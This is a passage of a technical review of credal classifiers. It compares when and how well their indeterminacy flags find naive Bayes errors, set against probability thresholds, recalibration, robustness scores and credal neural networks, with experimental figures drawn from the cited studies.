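On anneal and dermatology, nearly all the flags that disappeared were false alarms. On tae, the new answers were barely better than a random choice among three classes, so most of those flags had been justified. The same change to the credal set had different effects depending on why the original classifier had been indeterminate. These accuracies are for the Extreme Prior classifier, which can differ from naive Bayes, but the contrast between datasets is too large to be explained by that difference.

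For the likelihood-based classifier, a lower α means a larger credal set. On the nine two-class data sets, it flagged roughly 15% of naive Bayes's errors with α = 0.75, while the naive credal classifier flagged roughly 10% with ε = 0.05. The likelihood-based classifier also raised more false alarms, since it flagged more instances and naive Bayes was right on a larger share of them. With α fixed, the share of errors it flags falls less as training data accumulate than the naive credal classifier's share does. On the artificial data, α = 0.75 flagged about 35% of the errors with 25 training cases and about 34% with 50.

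### Why comparisons need equal determinacy

The trade-off makes it hard to say which of two credal classifiers is better at finding hard instances. On the nine data sets, the likelihood-based classifier caught more errors, but the naive credal classifier picked out harder instances. The first advantage can come from flagging more instances, and the second from flagging fewer.

The same problem affects comparisons between the studies covered earlier. The one-dependence ensemble with compression weights had the lowest accuracy on flagged instances, so its flags look the most reliable, but they caught only about 3% of the errors. Credal model averaging flagged easier instances but caught nearly half of the errors, because it flagged far more instances. Both shares are rough because they come from averages over different collections of data sets. Since the two methods differ in determinacy, these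 figures don't show which is better at finding hard instances.

A single score that combines both kinds of failure would avoid the problem. An early attempt was discounted accuracy, which gives a credit of 1/k to a set of k classes that contains the true class. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this rule from a betting game. A betting house accepts only bets on a single class, and pays 1 if the class is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A credal classifier that returns k classes must therefore choose one of them, possibly at random. If it favours some classes, the true class may be one it rarely picks. Choosing each with equal probability guarantees an average payment of 1/k whenever the set contains the true class, and no other strategy guarantees more.

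Zaffalon and colleagues point out that, under this rule, a credal classifier can outscore a precise one that always picks from the credal classifier's set only if the precise one does worse than a random pick from that set. Naive Bayes did worse than a random pick on pendigits, but not on most of the data sets with more than two classes. On the eight two-class data sets from 2008, it was right on just under half of the flagged instances, so flagging them gained almost nothing.

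*Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) compares two doctors, one who always lists every possible disease and one who always names a single disease at random. Discounted accuracy gives both the same score on average, although the first doctor admits to not knowing. The paper therefore adds a component that depends on how much the user dislikes variable results. Suppose a user values a correct set of two classes at 0.65 instead of 0.5. Flagging a two-class instance is then worthwhile if naive Bayes would be right less than 65% of the time, so many flags that looked like false alarms become worthwhile. Two users with different preferences can therefore rank the same classifiers differently.

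Antonucci and colleagues instead compared their classifiers at settings where both flagged about the same share of instances, which they found by trying four values of ε and four of α. With 25 training cases, ε = 0.25 and α = 0.75 both gave a determinacy of 90.1%, and the two classifiers caught 34% and 35% of the errors. With 100 cases, the closest match to ε = 0.25 was α = 0.95. They found no general way to predict which settings would match, so a fair comparison requires a new search for each data set and sample size.

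## Does the flag say more than the precise classifier's own probability?

The flag probably adds information to the precise classifier's own probability, at least when training data are scarce. When Corani and Zaffalon compared instances to which naive Bayes gave similar probabilities, they found it less accurate on the flagged ones, even where its probability was above 90%. This doesn't show that the flag is a better way to choose which instances to set aside, because a threshold on the naive Bayes probability also finds hard instances, and none of the experiments below compared the two rules with the same number of instances set aside.

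### The sceptic's case

A precise classifier can also decline to answer. Under Chow's rule (1970), it rejects an instance if its highest class probability, p, is below a threshold. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and passing the instance to a person has a loss of c. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it is better only if p is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 80%. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020).

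If the naive Bayes probabilities are exact, no rule has a lower expected loss than the best one based on them, so the flag can only help where they are wrong. An exact 68% chance of being right is the same whether it was estimated from two training cases or two thousand.

In practice, a classifier's probabilities are usually inexact, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) reports an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a threshold on a classifier's own confidence is generally not the best rule for rejecting instances unless the classifier is already the best possible one. They instead train a separate rejection rule alongside the classifier. This leaves room for a better signal than the naive Bayes probability, but their argument doesn't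 show that the credal flag is that signal.

The sceptic can therefore still say that the flag is a roundabout way of setting a threshold on naive Bayes's own probability, because naive Bayes is wrong more often when that probability is low and most flagged instances have low probabilities.

### If every interval had the same width

Corani and Zaffalon concede that, with two classes, the flag would add nothing to the naive Bayes probability if every interval had the same width. If each interval were 20 percentage points wide and centred on that probability, the flagged instances would be those where naive Bayes gives the more probable class less than 60%.

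They reply that the interval's width can vary between instances with the same precise probability. Naive Bayes gave both instances in the opening section a probability of 68%, but one had an interval 51 points wide and the other 6 points wide.

Naive Bayes can even be confident where there are almost no data. Suppose there are 100 training cases of class 1 and 80 of class 2, with five features that take three values each. A new instance has five values that each occurred once in class 1, possibly all in the same training case, and never in class 2. With add-one smoothing, each feature multiplies the odds on class 1 by about 1.6, and naive Bayes gives class 1 a probability of 93%. The prior least favorable to class 1 has the same effect as adding one case of class 2 with those five values, and it lowers the probability to 30%. The credal classifier therefore returns both classes, while a rule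 that flags naive Bayes probabilities below 90% would not flag the instance.

### Accuracy at similar probabilities

Corani and Zaffalon first used spect, a two-class data set, to test whether such instances are really harder. They trained on only 67 instances, so that the prior would matter, and tested on the other 200. They repeated this 100 times, deleting different values at random each time, and grouped the predictions by naive Bayes probability into bins five percentage points wide.

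The credal classifier flagged every instance for which naive Bayes's probability was below 75%, and naive Bayes did no better than guessing on those instances. Above 80%, the credal classifier returned a single class much more often. At each probability level above 80%, naive Bayes was far less accurate on the flagged instances than on the unflagged ones, and some flagged instances had probabilities above 85%.

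Only the result above 80% is evidence that the flag adds to the precise classifier's own probability, because a threshold on that probability can't reproduce it. Below 75% every instance was flagged, so a threshold of 75% would have set aside the same ones. Corani and Zaffalon compare the flag with a user who doubts only probabilities below 55%, but the user could choose a higher threshold. The result above 80% rests on few cases, though. Every run used the same 200 test instances, an average of 20 for each of the ten probability ranges.

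On spambase, the credal classifier returned a single class for about 40% of the instances to which naive Bayes gave a probability between 50% and 55%. The flag and a probability threshold clearly pick different instances here, but the difference counts against the flag. Naive Bayes gets nearly half of such instances wrong unless it is badly underconfident, and a threshold at 55% would flag them all. As with the bag with 43 blue marbles in 100, there are plenty of data and the call is close.

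Corani and Zaffalon then pooled the predictions on all 18 data sets, this time training on half of each. They left out predictions with a probability below 55%, because a low top probability is harder to interpret when there are more than two classes. Naive Bayes was less accurate on flagged instances at each level of probability, and the gap was largest where naive Bayes was confident. The table covers the 62% of all instances on which its probability was above 90%. The last two rows follow from the others.

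| Naive Bayes probability above 90% | MAR treatment, random deletion | Every missing value allowed, deletion from half of each range |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 1.5% | 34% |
| Naive Bayes, unflagged | 94% | 96% |
| Naive Bayes, flagged | 54% | 89% |
| Errors caught | 10% | 59% |
| Correct predictions flagged | 1% | 32% |

Naive Bayes is badly overconfident on the predictions that the MAR version flags. When its stated probability is above 90%, it is right on only 54% of them, and a gap of 40 points is hard to dismiss. But the flag misses most of the confident errors. In 10,000 confident predictions, the MAR version would flag 150, of which 69 would be errors, and miss 591 other errors. The conservative version catches more errors, but naive Bayes is right on nearly nine in ten of the predictions that version flags.

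Two features of the analysis probably inflate the 40 points. First, the range from 90% to 100% is wide, and flagged instances are likely to lie near its lower end, where a slightly higher probability threshold would also have flagged them. Second, the analysis pools the data sets, but a probability of 95% may be trustworthy on one and not on another.

Pooling data sets can by itself produce a large accuracy gap between flagged and unflagged predictions, as an invented example shows. Suppose one data set supplies 9,000 confident predictions, of which 97% are right and 0.3% flagged, and another supplies 1,000, of which 60% are right and 12% flagged. Even if the flag is unrelated to errors within each data set, the pooled accuracy is 94% on unflagged predictions and 67% on flagged ones, with 1.5% flagged overall. The real data partly resemble this example. Letter supplies far more flagged instances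 than pendigits does, and naive Bayes is less accurate on letter than on most of the other data sets. But pooling can't explain the results on spect, which is a single data set, and even the example's 67% requires a second data set where only 60% of confident predictions are right.

### Would recalibration remove the gap?

A classifier is calibrated if its predictions with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Naive Bayes tends to be overconfident. The usual correction is to take cases with known classes that were not used for training, check how often the classifier was right at each level of probability, and adjust its probabilities to match. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* lists several ways to do this, including fitting an S-shaped curve and isotonic regression, which fits a curve of any shape that never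 falls as the original probability rises.

Recalibration would fix much of what went wrong on spect by putting the rejection threshold in the right place. It would replace every probability between 50% and 75% with something near 50%, and Chow's rule would then reject those instances at any sensible abstention penalty. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) applies the same rule, which abstains at a penalty of 0.1 if the top probability is below 90%. With raw naive Bayes probabilities, the rule would have accepted 62% of the instances in the pooled data, including the flagged ones that naive Bayes got right 54% of the time.

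Recalibration can't separate two instances with the same naive Bayes probability for the same class. It would change 68% to the same value for both instances in the opening example. If naive Bayes is less accurate on flagged instances than on unflagged ones with exactly the same probability, no recalibration that uses the probability alone can remove the gap. The five-point ranges on spect suggest that such a gap exists. In the wide range above 90%, recalibration would probably remove some of the gap.

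Recalibration also needs data, and the flag is raised most often when data are scarce. Setting aside 20 of the 67 training cases in spect for recalibration would leave 47 for training, and an accuracy of 75% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Cross-validation would use the cases more efficiently, but there would still be only 67 of them.

A better option for the sceptic is to change the prior. If the real frequencies were distributed as add-one smoothing assumes, naive Bayes would be right equally often, on average, on instances with equal probabilities, however little data lay behind them. A gap in accuracy at equal probabilities is therefore a sign that the prior or the independence assumption is wrong. In the opening example, giving each class and feature value half an imaginary case instead of a whole one raises the first instance's probability to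 75%, and giving them two lowers it to 62%. The second instance stays between 67% and 68%. Choosing the smoothing by cross-validation could separate the two without a credal set. The flag marks the instances for which the choice of smoothing matters, which is useful if the training set is too small to choose it well.

Corani and Zaffalon neither recalibrated naive Bayes nor tuned its smoothing. The most direct test of the sceptic's claim would be to do both and then measure the gap. Someone may already have published such an experiment.

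### What the 2011 utility comparison tested

In their 2011 paper, Zaffalon and colleagues compared naive Bayes with the naive credal classifier on two-class problems and valued a correct pair of classes at 0.65, not at the 0.5 that discounted accuracy gives. They argue that a reasonable user would choose a value between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.65, the credal classifier comes out ahead if naive Bayes is right on fewer than 65% of the flagged instances. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its numbers follow the correct version.)

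The first experiments used artificial data with ten two-valued features, with 4,000 experiments for each size of training set. With 25 training cases, the credal classifier flagged 20% of the instances, and naive Bayes was right on 64% of those. With 100 cases, it flagged 4%, and naive Bayes was right on 54% of those. The credal classifier had slightly higher average utility at each size. The gain is the share flagged multiplied by the difference between 65% and naive Bayes's accuracy on the flagged instances, or about 0.2 points with 25 cases and 0.4 with 100.

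Next they trained on samples of 5 to 150 instances from kr-kp, a chess data set with 36 features and roughly 3,200 instances. The table shows five of the eight sample sizes. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Training cases | Share flagged | Naive Bayes, flagged | Credal gain if a pair is worth 0.65 | Credal gain if a pair is worth 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 59% | 5.9 points | 1.0 |
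| 10 | 90% | 65% | 0 | −4.5 |
| 30 | 59% | 64% | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| 50 | 40% | 62% | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 150 | 15% | 59% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Zaffalon and colleagues note that a value of 0.6 would slightly favour naive Bayes, and they stress that the value must be elicited carefully. The value also depends on how many predictions the user cares about, because the variation that a cautious user dislikes averages out over many predictions. They compare a classifier that always returns both classes with one that guesses. If the user's utility is logarithmic, the cautious classifier's advantage over a run of predictions peaks at two predictions and then shrinks towards zero. A patient who will receive one diagnosis therefore has more reason to prefer a cautious classifier than a trader who makes hundreds of transactions.

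A larger limitation for the sceptic's question is that naive Bayes had to answer every instance, while the credal classifier could abstain. A user who values a pair at 0.65 should abstain whenever the most probable class's true probability is below 65%, and a well-calibrated naive Bayes with that threshold would also have gained. It might have gained more, since each of its abstentions would help on average, while abstaining on the instances the flag picked out with 25 training cases barely helped. The comparison therefore shows that abstaining can help, but not that the flag is better than naive Bayes's own probability at identifying when to abstain.

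### Setting the threshold against the flag

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022), in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, did give naive Bayes a threshold for abstaining. In their problems an instance could have several labels, such as the moods of a piece of music, and they treated each label as a separate yes-or-no question. The naive credal classifier abstained on a label if its probability interval for that label contained one half. Naive Bayes abstained if its probability was within a fixed distance of one half, from 15 to 45 percentage points depending on the run.

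As they then removed more training labels or replaced more of them at random, the credal classifier made fewer errors on the labels it still predicted. The threshold rule's error rate didn't fall in the same way, even when the rule accepted only probabilities below 5% or above 95%. When they reversed labels instead, the two rules behaved similarly. In another experiment they varied the share of the data used for training from 10% to 90%. The credal classifier abstained often with little data and rarely with a lot, while the amount hardly affected the threshold rule.

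The paper concludes that sets of probabilities are the better way to model uncertainty, but its experiments give the credal classifier two unfair advantages. First, they set the credal classifier's caution and the precise classifier's thresholds separately, so the two rules abstained on different numbers of labels. A rule that abstains more as data shrink will usually make fewer errors on the remaining labels, even if it doesn't drop the right ones. Second, the precise naive Bayes classifier used raw frequencies, without smoothing. A feature value that never occurred with a label then gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which no threshold will reject, and this happens more often as data shrink. Add-one smoothing would have prevented these extreme probabilities.

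They also criticise the threshold rule for still abstaining when data are plentiful. If the classes overlap, that is correct, because more data don't change how close the true class probabilities are.

A rough calculation suggests that the flag and a probability threshold would perform about equally well if they rejected the same number of instances. Naive Bayes was wrong on 6.6% of the pooled predictions above 90%. If its error rate on all the pooled predictions was near the 19.5% average over the 18 data sets, it was wrong on about 40% of those below 90%, and presumably more often on the least confident of these. The flag marks 9% of instances on average, with an error rate of 52%. A threshold that rejected only the least confident 9% might have a similar error rate. This estimate mixes pooled figures with averages over data sets, so it can't settle which rule is better.

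*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* sets out a more rigorous comparison, in which both classifiers face the same cost of rejection. The credal classifier would still return both classes for prior-dependent instances, but for the others it would weigh the cost using the lower and upper probabilities of each class. With a cost of 0.2, a classifier should answer only if its probability is above 80%. The second instance from the opening section has a probability between 64% and 70%, so rejecting it is better under every distribution in the credal set. With a cost of 0.4, the threshold drops to 60%, and answering is better under every distribution. Naive Bayes, at 68%, would answer both instances at that cost, while the credal classifier would still return two classes for the first. The two rules would then differ mainly on instances with wide intervals, and their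 total costs would show whether the credal classifier's extra caution is worthwhile. The comparison can be hard to carry out because some credal classifiers test for dominance without computing these lower and upper probabilities.

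## Can the flag become a graded score, and does that beat standard uncertainty scores?

The flag can become a graded score, but the evidence that it beats standard ones is mixed. For naive Bayes with plenty of clean training data, the score detects errors about as well as the classifier's own probability. It does somewhat better when the training set is small and noisy, and much better for a type of forest whose probabilities rank predictions badly. Almost all of this evidence comes from Adrián Detavernier and Jasper De Bock of Ghent University, who developed the score.

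### Enlarging the credal set

A credal classifier flags more instances as its credal set grows. One can turn the flag into a score by starting from the learned distribution alone, enlarging the set until a second class becomes possible, and recording the set's size at that point. Li and colleagues did this with s on land-cover images. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) generalized the method in *Robustness quantification* and call the score a robustness value.

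ε-contamination enlarges the credal set around the learned distribution p. At size ε, the set contains every mixture (1 − ε)p + εq, where q is any distribution. A prediction is robust at size ε if every distribution in the set gives the same class, that is, if a credal classifier using this set would be determinate. A credal classifier with a fixed ε therefore flags exactly the instances whose robustness value is ε or less. With the score, the user doesn't have to choose ε.

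The simplest version, the global measure, perturbs the joint distribution of class and features. Write p₁ for the joint probability of the predicted class and the instance's feature values, and p₂ for that of the runner-up class. (In naive Bayes, these are the scores before division by their sum.) The most harmful distribution in the set puts the whole of ε on the runner-up class combined with the instance's feature values. The two joint probabilities become (1 − ε)p₁ and (1 − ε)p₂ + ε, and they are equal when ε/(1 − ε) = p₁ − p₂. If D is the gap p₁ − p₂, the robustness value is

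r = D/(1 + D)

and it never exceeds one half.

The margin, a standard uncertainty score, also subtracts the runner-up's probability from the favourite's, but it uses the probabilities of the classes given the features. D equals the margin multiplied by the probability of the feature values, so an instance with an unusual combination of features gets a low global value even if its class looks clear.

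The global measure can give too much weight to how common a combination of features is. Suppose one combination makes up 30% of the data and has a 60 to 40 class split, while another makes up 1% and has a 99 to 1 split. D is 0.06 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, so the global measure ranks the first as far more reliable, although predictions on it will be wrong 40% of the time.

The local measure perturbs each of the model's parameters separately, which in naive Bayes are the class and feature frequencies. With k features, a predicted class c′ and a rival c″, the prediction stops being robust when

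(P(c″) + x) × (P(a₁ | c″) + x) × … × (P(aₖ | c″) + x) = P(c′) × P(a₁ | c′) × … × P(aₖ | c′)

where x = ε/(1 − ε). If there are several rivals, the first to catch up sets the value. The left side rises steadily with x, so a simple numerical search finds the answer.

Adding the same amount to every frequency helps a rival most where its frequency is small. On instance A from the opening example, the first feature value has a smoothed frequency of only 4.3% in class 2, and adding 3.4 percentage points nearly doubles it. On B, the corresponding frequency is 43%, so adding 3.4 points changes it little. The table uses add-one smoothing.

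| | Naive Bayes, class 1 | Margin | Global robustness | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 35 points | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| B | 68% | 35 points | 8.4% | 10.8% |

Both measures separate A from B, which the naive Bayes probability cannot do. But they leave out the number of training cases, which the naive credal classifier takes into account. Multiplying every count in the example by ten would raise the s needed to flag B from 6.3 to about 63, but would raise B's local robustness only from 10.8% to 11.2%. The omission is deliberate, because a robustness value describes how wrong the model could be without changing the prediction, not how wrong it probably is. But this means a class with five training cases gets the same ε as a class with 500, although its frequencies are much less certain.

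### Accuracy-rejection curves

In the earlier comparisons, the credal flag and the probability threshold set aside different numbers of instances. Accuracy-rejection curves avoid this problem by comparing scores at the same share of instances removed. Each curve plots accuracy on the remaining test instances against the share removed, starting with those the score ranks as least trusted. A fixed credal flag corresponds to a single point on the curve.

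A useful score makes the accuracy-rejection curve rise, while rejecting instances in random order leaves it flat on average. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a random order gives an area of about 0.80, and a perfect order, which rejects every error first, gives about 0.98.

The area under the curve counts a rejection rate of 95% as heavily as one of 5%, although few instances remain at high rates, so one confident mistake can noticeably lower the area on a small test set. With 60 instances and a single error, the area is nearly 1 if the score ranks the error as the least trusted prediction, but about 0.92 if it ranks the error as the most trusted. The area can also hide a curve that rises and then falls, so *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) adds a second measure, the share of steps at which the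 curve does not drop.

### Results on 14 data sets

Detavernier and De Bock (2026) made the main comparison in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, using 14 UCI data sets of 148 to 3,000 instances. They removed continuous features and instances with missing values, then trained on 60% of the data. They also tuned the smoothing of naive Bayes by cross-validation, which made the comparison fairer to the precise classifier than Corani and Zaffalon's experiments were.

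They compared the two robustness measures with six uncertainty scores. Three use the classifier's own probabilities: one minus the top probability, the margin, and the entropy of the class probabilities. These three rank instances identically when there are only two classes, as in ten of the 14 data sets. The other three scores use ten models, each trained on a random resample of the training set. The entropy of the models' averaged probabilities measures total uncertainty, and the average of their separate entropies measures the aleatoric part. The difference between the two measures the epistemic part, which is large when the models disagree.

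The experiments all used both naive Bayes and generative forests. A generative forest is a set of decision trees that describes how features and classes occur together. For these forests, the local measure perturbs the weights at the trees' branching points. The table gives areas under the accuracy-rejection curve, averaged here over the 14 data sets.

| Score | Naive Bayes | Naive Bayes, 50 noisy training cases | Generative forest |
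|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own top probability | 0.893 | 0.829 | 0.847 |
| Ten models, total uncertainty | 0.896 | 0.834 | 0.879 |
| Ten models, epistemic uncertainty | 0.880 | 0.827 | 0.886 |
| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.861 |
| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.842 | 0.896 |

For naive Bayes in the standard setting, local robustness had the largest area on six data sets, more than any of the other seven scores. But on average it was slightly worse than the classifier's own top probability. It beat that probability on eight data sets by 0.2 to 2.4 points and lost on six by 0.5 to 5.5 points, with the largest loss on SPECT Heart, a data set of heart scans. Counting wins overstates its performance because its losses were larger than its gains.

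Global robustness did poorly, with an area of 0.574 on SPECT Heart against 0.946 for the top probability. With 22 features, the probability of any exact combination of values is tiny and varies greatly between instances, so it probably affects the ranking much more than the margin does.

The results for generative forests look much better. Local robustness beat the forest's own top probability on 12 of the 14 data sets, and by an average of 4.9 points across all 14. About half of that average comes from two data sets for predicting whether students pass a course, where the gains were 15 and 18.5 points. Much of the advantage seems to come from a weak baseline, since total uncertainty from ten forests also beat the single forest's probability, by 3.2 points. Local robustness still beat the epistemic score from ten forests by one point.

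Small differences in these results mean little. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, had run naive Bayes on the same 14 data sets and found no clear winner between the two kinds of score. On four of them (breast cancer, lymphography, healthy ageing and the smaller solar flare set), the better score, entropy or local robustness, differs between the two papers. On heart disease (297 instances), the area for entropy was 0.760 in the first paper and 0.871 in the second. The split into training and test data can apparently matter much more than the choice of score, and neither paper gives a standard deviation.

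### Small training sets and distribution shift

Detavernier and De Bock expected robustness to help most when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Estimating how much the distribution has changed normally requires labelled cases from the new setting, but calculating robustness doesn't, because it measures how much the distribution could change before the prediction did.

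Their first paper tested this on artificial data with three classes and four features. The training sets had 25, 50 or 100 instances, drawn from a distribution that mixed the test distribution with up to 40% of a random one. They trained naive Bayes on 100 training sets for each combination of size and shift, and tested it on the same 1,000 instances. As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the curves for the uncertainty scores fell well below those for both robustness measures, which dropped considerably only with 25 training instances and the greatest shift. The robustness scores also varied less between training sets. The paper plots these results but gives no numbers.

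On the UCI data, Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes on 50, 100 or 200 cases, replaced up to 20% of the feature values in those cases with wrong ones, and averaged over seven random samples for each combination. On one of the student data sets, the gap in favour of robustness grew as the noise increased and the training set shrank, and noise had the clearer effect. In the hardest setting, with 50 cases and 20% noise, local robustness had the largest area on nine of the 14 data sets. It beat the classifier's own probability on 12, with an average lead of 1.3 points, and lost to it on Adult and SPECT Heart, by 0.5 and 2.6 points.

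This is the best evidence that a graded version of the flag adds something to naive Bayes's own probability, because the smoothing was tuned and every score set aside the same number of instances. But the lead is modest. Several of the data sets are closely related (two on students, two on solar flares), so 12 wins out of 14 are weaker evidence than they would be if the data sets were unrelated.

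The experiments also used a kind of shift that resembles the perturbations behind the score. Replacing 20% of a feature's values at random turns each frequency into a mixture of 80% of the old frequency and 20% of something else, which is ε-contamination with ε = 0.2. In the artificial data, the training distribution was a mixture of the same form as the global measure's neighbourhood. This may explain why the global measure did better than the local one there when the training set was small and the shift large, but poorly on real data. (The match is not exact, since the score perturbs the noisy distribution and not the clean one.)

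Real shifts may differ from the ones in these experiments. Like the fixed flag, a robustness value does not detect when familiar feature values start to go with a different class. The experiments put the noise in the training data and left the test data clean. Neither paper tested the opposite case, such as a hospital that trains on good images and then buys a worse scanner.

### Combining the two kinds of score

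If robustness and uncertainty pick out different errors, combining them should do better than using either alone. Detavernier and De Bock combined them by averaging ranks. An instance that ranks 10th by uncertainty and 200th by robustness gets an average rank of 105 if both count equally. For each data set, they chose the weight by trying a range of values on the training data and keeping the one with the largest area. To reduce overfitting, they then adjusted the weight by an amount set by cross-validation.

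For naive Bayes, they combined local robustness with the aleatoric score from ten models. The average area was 0.898, against 0.894 for the aleatoric score alone and 0.887 for robustness alone. The gain is small, but the combination never fell more than 0.1 points below the aleatoric score on any data set, and it gained more than a point on two. Global robustness, which was weak on its own, also added about 0.3 points when combined with the aleatoric score, so it contains some information about errors that the aleatoric score lacks.

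The procedure gave robustness no weight on five data sets. On one of these, a student data set, that was a mistake, because robustness alone had an area of 0.944, compared with 0.931 for the combination.

With generative forests, the procedure set the weight to 0 or 1 on 12 of the 14 data sets, so the combination used only one of the two scores. Detavernier and De Bock take this as a possible sign of overfitting. The combination's average area was 0.897, almost the same as that of local robustness alone. In the 2025 comparison, combining robustness with the epistemic score brought no clear gain over the epistemic score alone.

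### Other kinds of neighbourhood

ε-contamination is only one way to enlarge a set of distributions. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, extended the local measure to any kind of neighbourhood and tried two others. A total variation neighbourhood of size δ allows at most δ of the probability to move from some outcomes to others. A chi-squared neighbourhood limits the sum of the squared changes, each divided by the original probability. The table shows how far a single frequency can move at size 0.03, although equal sizes do not mean equal amounts of change for different kinds of neighbourhood.

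| Neighbourhood of size 0.03 | A frequency of 4% | A frequency of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ε-contamination | 3.9% to 6.9% | 48.5% to 51.5% |
| Total variation | 1% to 7% | 47% to 53% |
| Chi-squared | 0.6% to 7.4% | 41% to 59% |

The chi-squared neighbourhood lets a frequency q move by up to √(δq(1 − q)). The standard error of a frequency measured on n cases is √(q(1 − q)/n), so setting δ = 1/n lets every frequency move by up to one standard error. This neighbourhood is the closest of the three to ordinary sampling error.

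Under total variation, a frequency of 4% can fall to zero once the credal set reaches size 0.04. A prediction's robustness therefore cannot exceed the smallest frequency in its own product, so one rare feature value is enough to make the robustness low. This resembles the feature problem in the naive credal classifier.

The experiments used 11 of the earlier data sets and repeated the split into training and test data ten times, an improvement on a single split. They also measured accuracy on the instances that remained at particular rejection rates. The table gives the averages over the 11 data sets for six of the nine scores.

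| Score | Naive Bayes, 10% rejected | Naive Bayes, 90% rejected | Naive Bayes, area | Forest, 10% rejected | Forest, 90% rejected | Forest, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own top probability | 82.2% | 91.6% | 0.879 | 83.8% | 81.4% | 0.842 |
| Ten models, total uncertainty | 82.5% | 92.3% | 0.882 | 84.1% | 87.8% | 0.871 |
| Ten models, epistemic uncertainty | 81.9% | 92.5% | 0.877 | 83.7% | 91.7% | 0.877 |
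| Robustness, ε-contamination | 82.1% | 92.6% | 0.881 | 83.8% | 90.2% | 0.878 |
| Robustness, total variation | 82.0% | 91.7% | 0.877 | 84.0% | 90.5% | 0.880 |
| Robustness, chi-squared | 82.2% | 93.1% | 0.884 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 0.880 |

At a rejection rate of 10%, all the scores are within 0.6 points of one another for either classifier, so the choice of score hardly matters at this rate on these data. The naive credal classifier flagged a similar share of instances, 9%, on the 18 benchmark data sets.

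The scores differ much more at the other end of the curve. When only the most trusted tenth of naive Bayes predictions is kept, accuracy is 93.1% with the chi-squared version and 91.6% with the classifier's own probability. For the forest, the accuracies are 90.4% and 81.4%.

The forest's own probability is a poor guide to accuracy. Its most confident tenth of predictions is less accurate than the 90% left after the first rejections. This is probably because the forest estimates the frequencies in its leaves without smoothing, so a leaf with only a few training cases, all of one class, gives that class a probability of 100%. Robustness therefore looks best against a flawed baseline, and better smoothing might close much of the gap. The experiments did not test this or include an ordinary random forest.

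Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best score, because the differences are small and the ranking changes with the classifier and the rejection rate. They do point out a practical advantage of robustness values, which need only the classifier the user already has, while the scores that use ten models require retraining it on ten resamples.

### Credal neural networks

A neural network has no table of counts, so the imprecise Dirichlet model cannot supply its credal set. The usual substitute is an ensemble, which is several networks trained separately from different random starting points. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class. The credal set contains every distribution within these limits.

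Credal sets can also be built from networks that each output a lower and an upper probability for every class, as in the credal deep ensembles described in *Epistemic Deep Learning*. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that networks with different random starts disagree mainly because of randomness in training. Its method, CreDRO, instead uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a network to do well even if the data change somewhat. The paper reports that CreDRO consistently beats ordinary deep ensembles and other credal classifiers at recognising unfamiliar data and at choosing which predictions to reject. Because that comparison is with other ensembles, it doesn't show how much CreDRO gains over a single network's own probability.

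Researchers often summarise a credal set by a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which can differ sharply from the flag. With two classes, one measure is the width of the interval for a class. Another, the entropy difference, is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Suppose a class's interval is 5% to 25% for one instance and 45% to 55% for another. A credal classifier flags the second and returns a single class for the first. But the first interval is twice as wide, and its entropy difference is 0.52, against 0.007 for the second. A user who rejects instances by epistemic uncertainty would reject the first before the second, even though the second's two classes are about equally likely.

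To test whether credal sets themselves are an improvement, Wang and colleagues represented the same networks' predictions both as a credal set and as a distribution that gives each prediction equal weight. They used three measures of epistemic uncertainty for each representation, on 14 benchmark tasks and six kinds of network, with ten runs of each. Neither representation was consistently better across the measures. The differences were clearer in recognising unfamiliar data than in choosing predictions to reject, so using a credal set seems to matter less for finding errors.

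Some credal networks also abstain when uncertainty is too high. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) proposes two such methods. Both start from a posterior network, which converts an image into virtual counts for each class, with low counts for images unlike the training data. The first method, CDEC, trains several of these networks and forms a credal set from their predictions. The second, IDEC, uses one network and widens its probabilities into intervals by a factor. In the paper's example, the network gives four classes probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, and the interval for the first class runs from about 47% to 86%.

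IDEC calculates the widening factor from the same four probabilities, so two images with identical probabilities get identical intervals. Like intervals of constant width, these therefore cannot show that one prediction rests on less evidence. IDEC's uncertainty score is the variance of the class label, with the classes numbered from 1 upwards. An even split between classes 1 and 2 has a variance of 0.25, while an even split between classes 1 and 10 has a variance of 20.25, although both are ties. Renumbering the classes could therefore change which images the method leaves unclassified.

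Caprio and colleagues report competitive accuracy and very good detection of unfamiliar images, such as pictures of clothing shown to a network trained on handwritten digits. Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from finding errors, because many errors on digits come from badly written digits that look like two numbers at once. Their experiments compare CDEC and IDEC with a single posterior network and a group of three, not with an ordinary network.

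### Epistemic uncertainty against plain confidence

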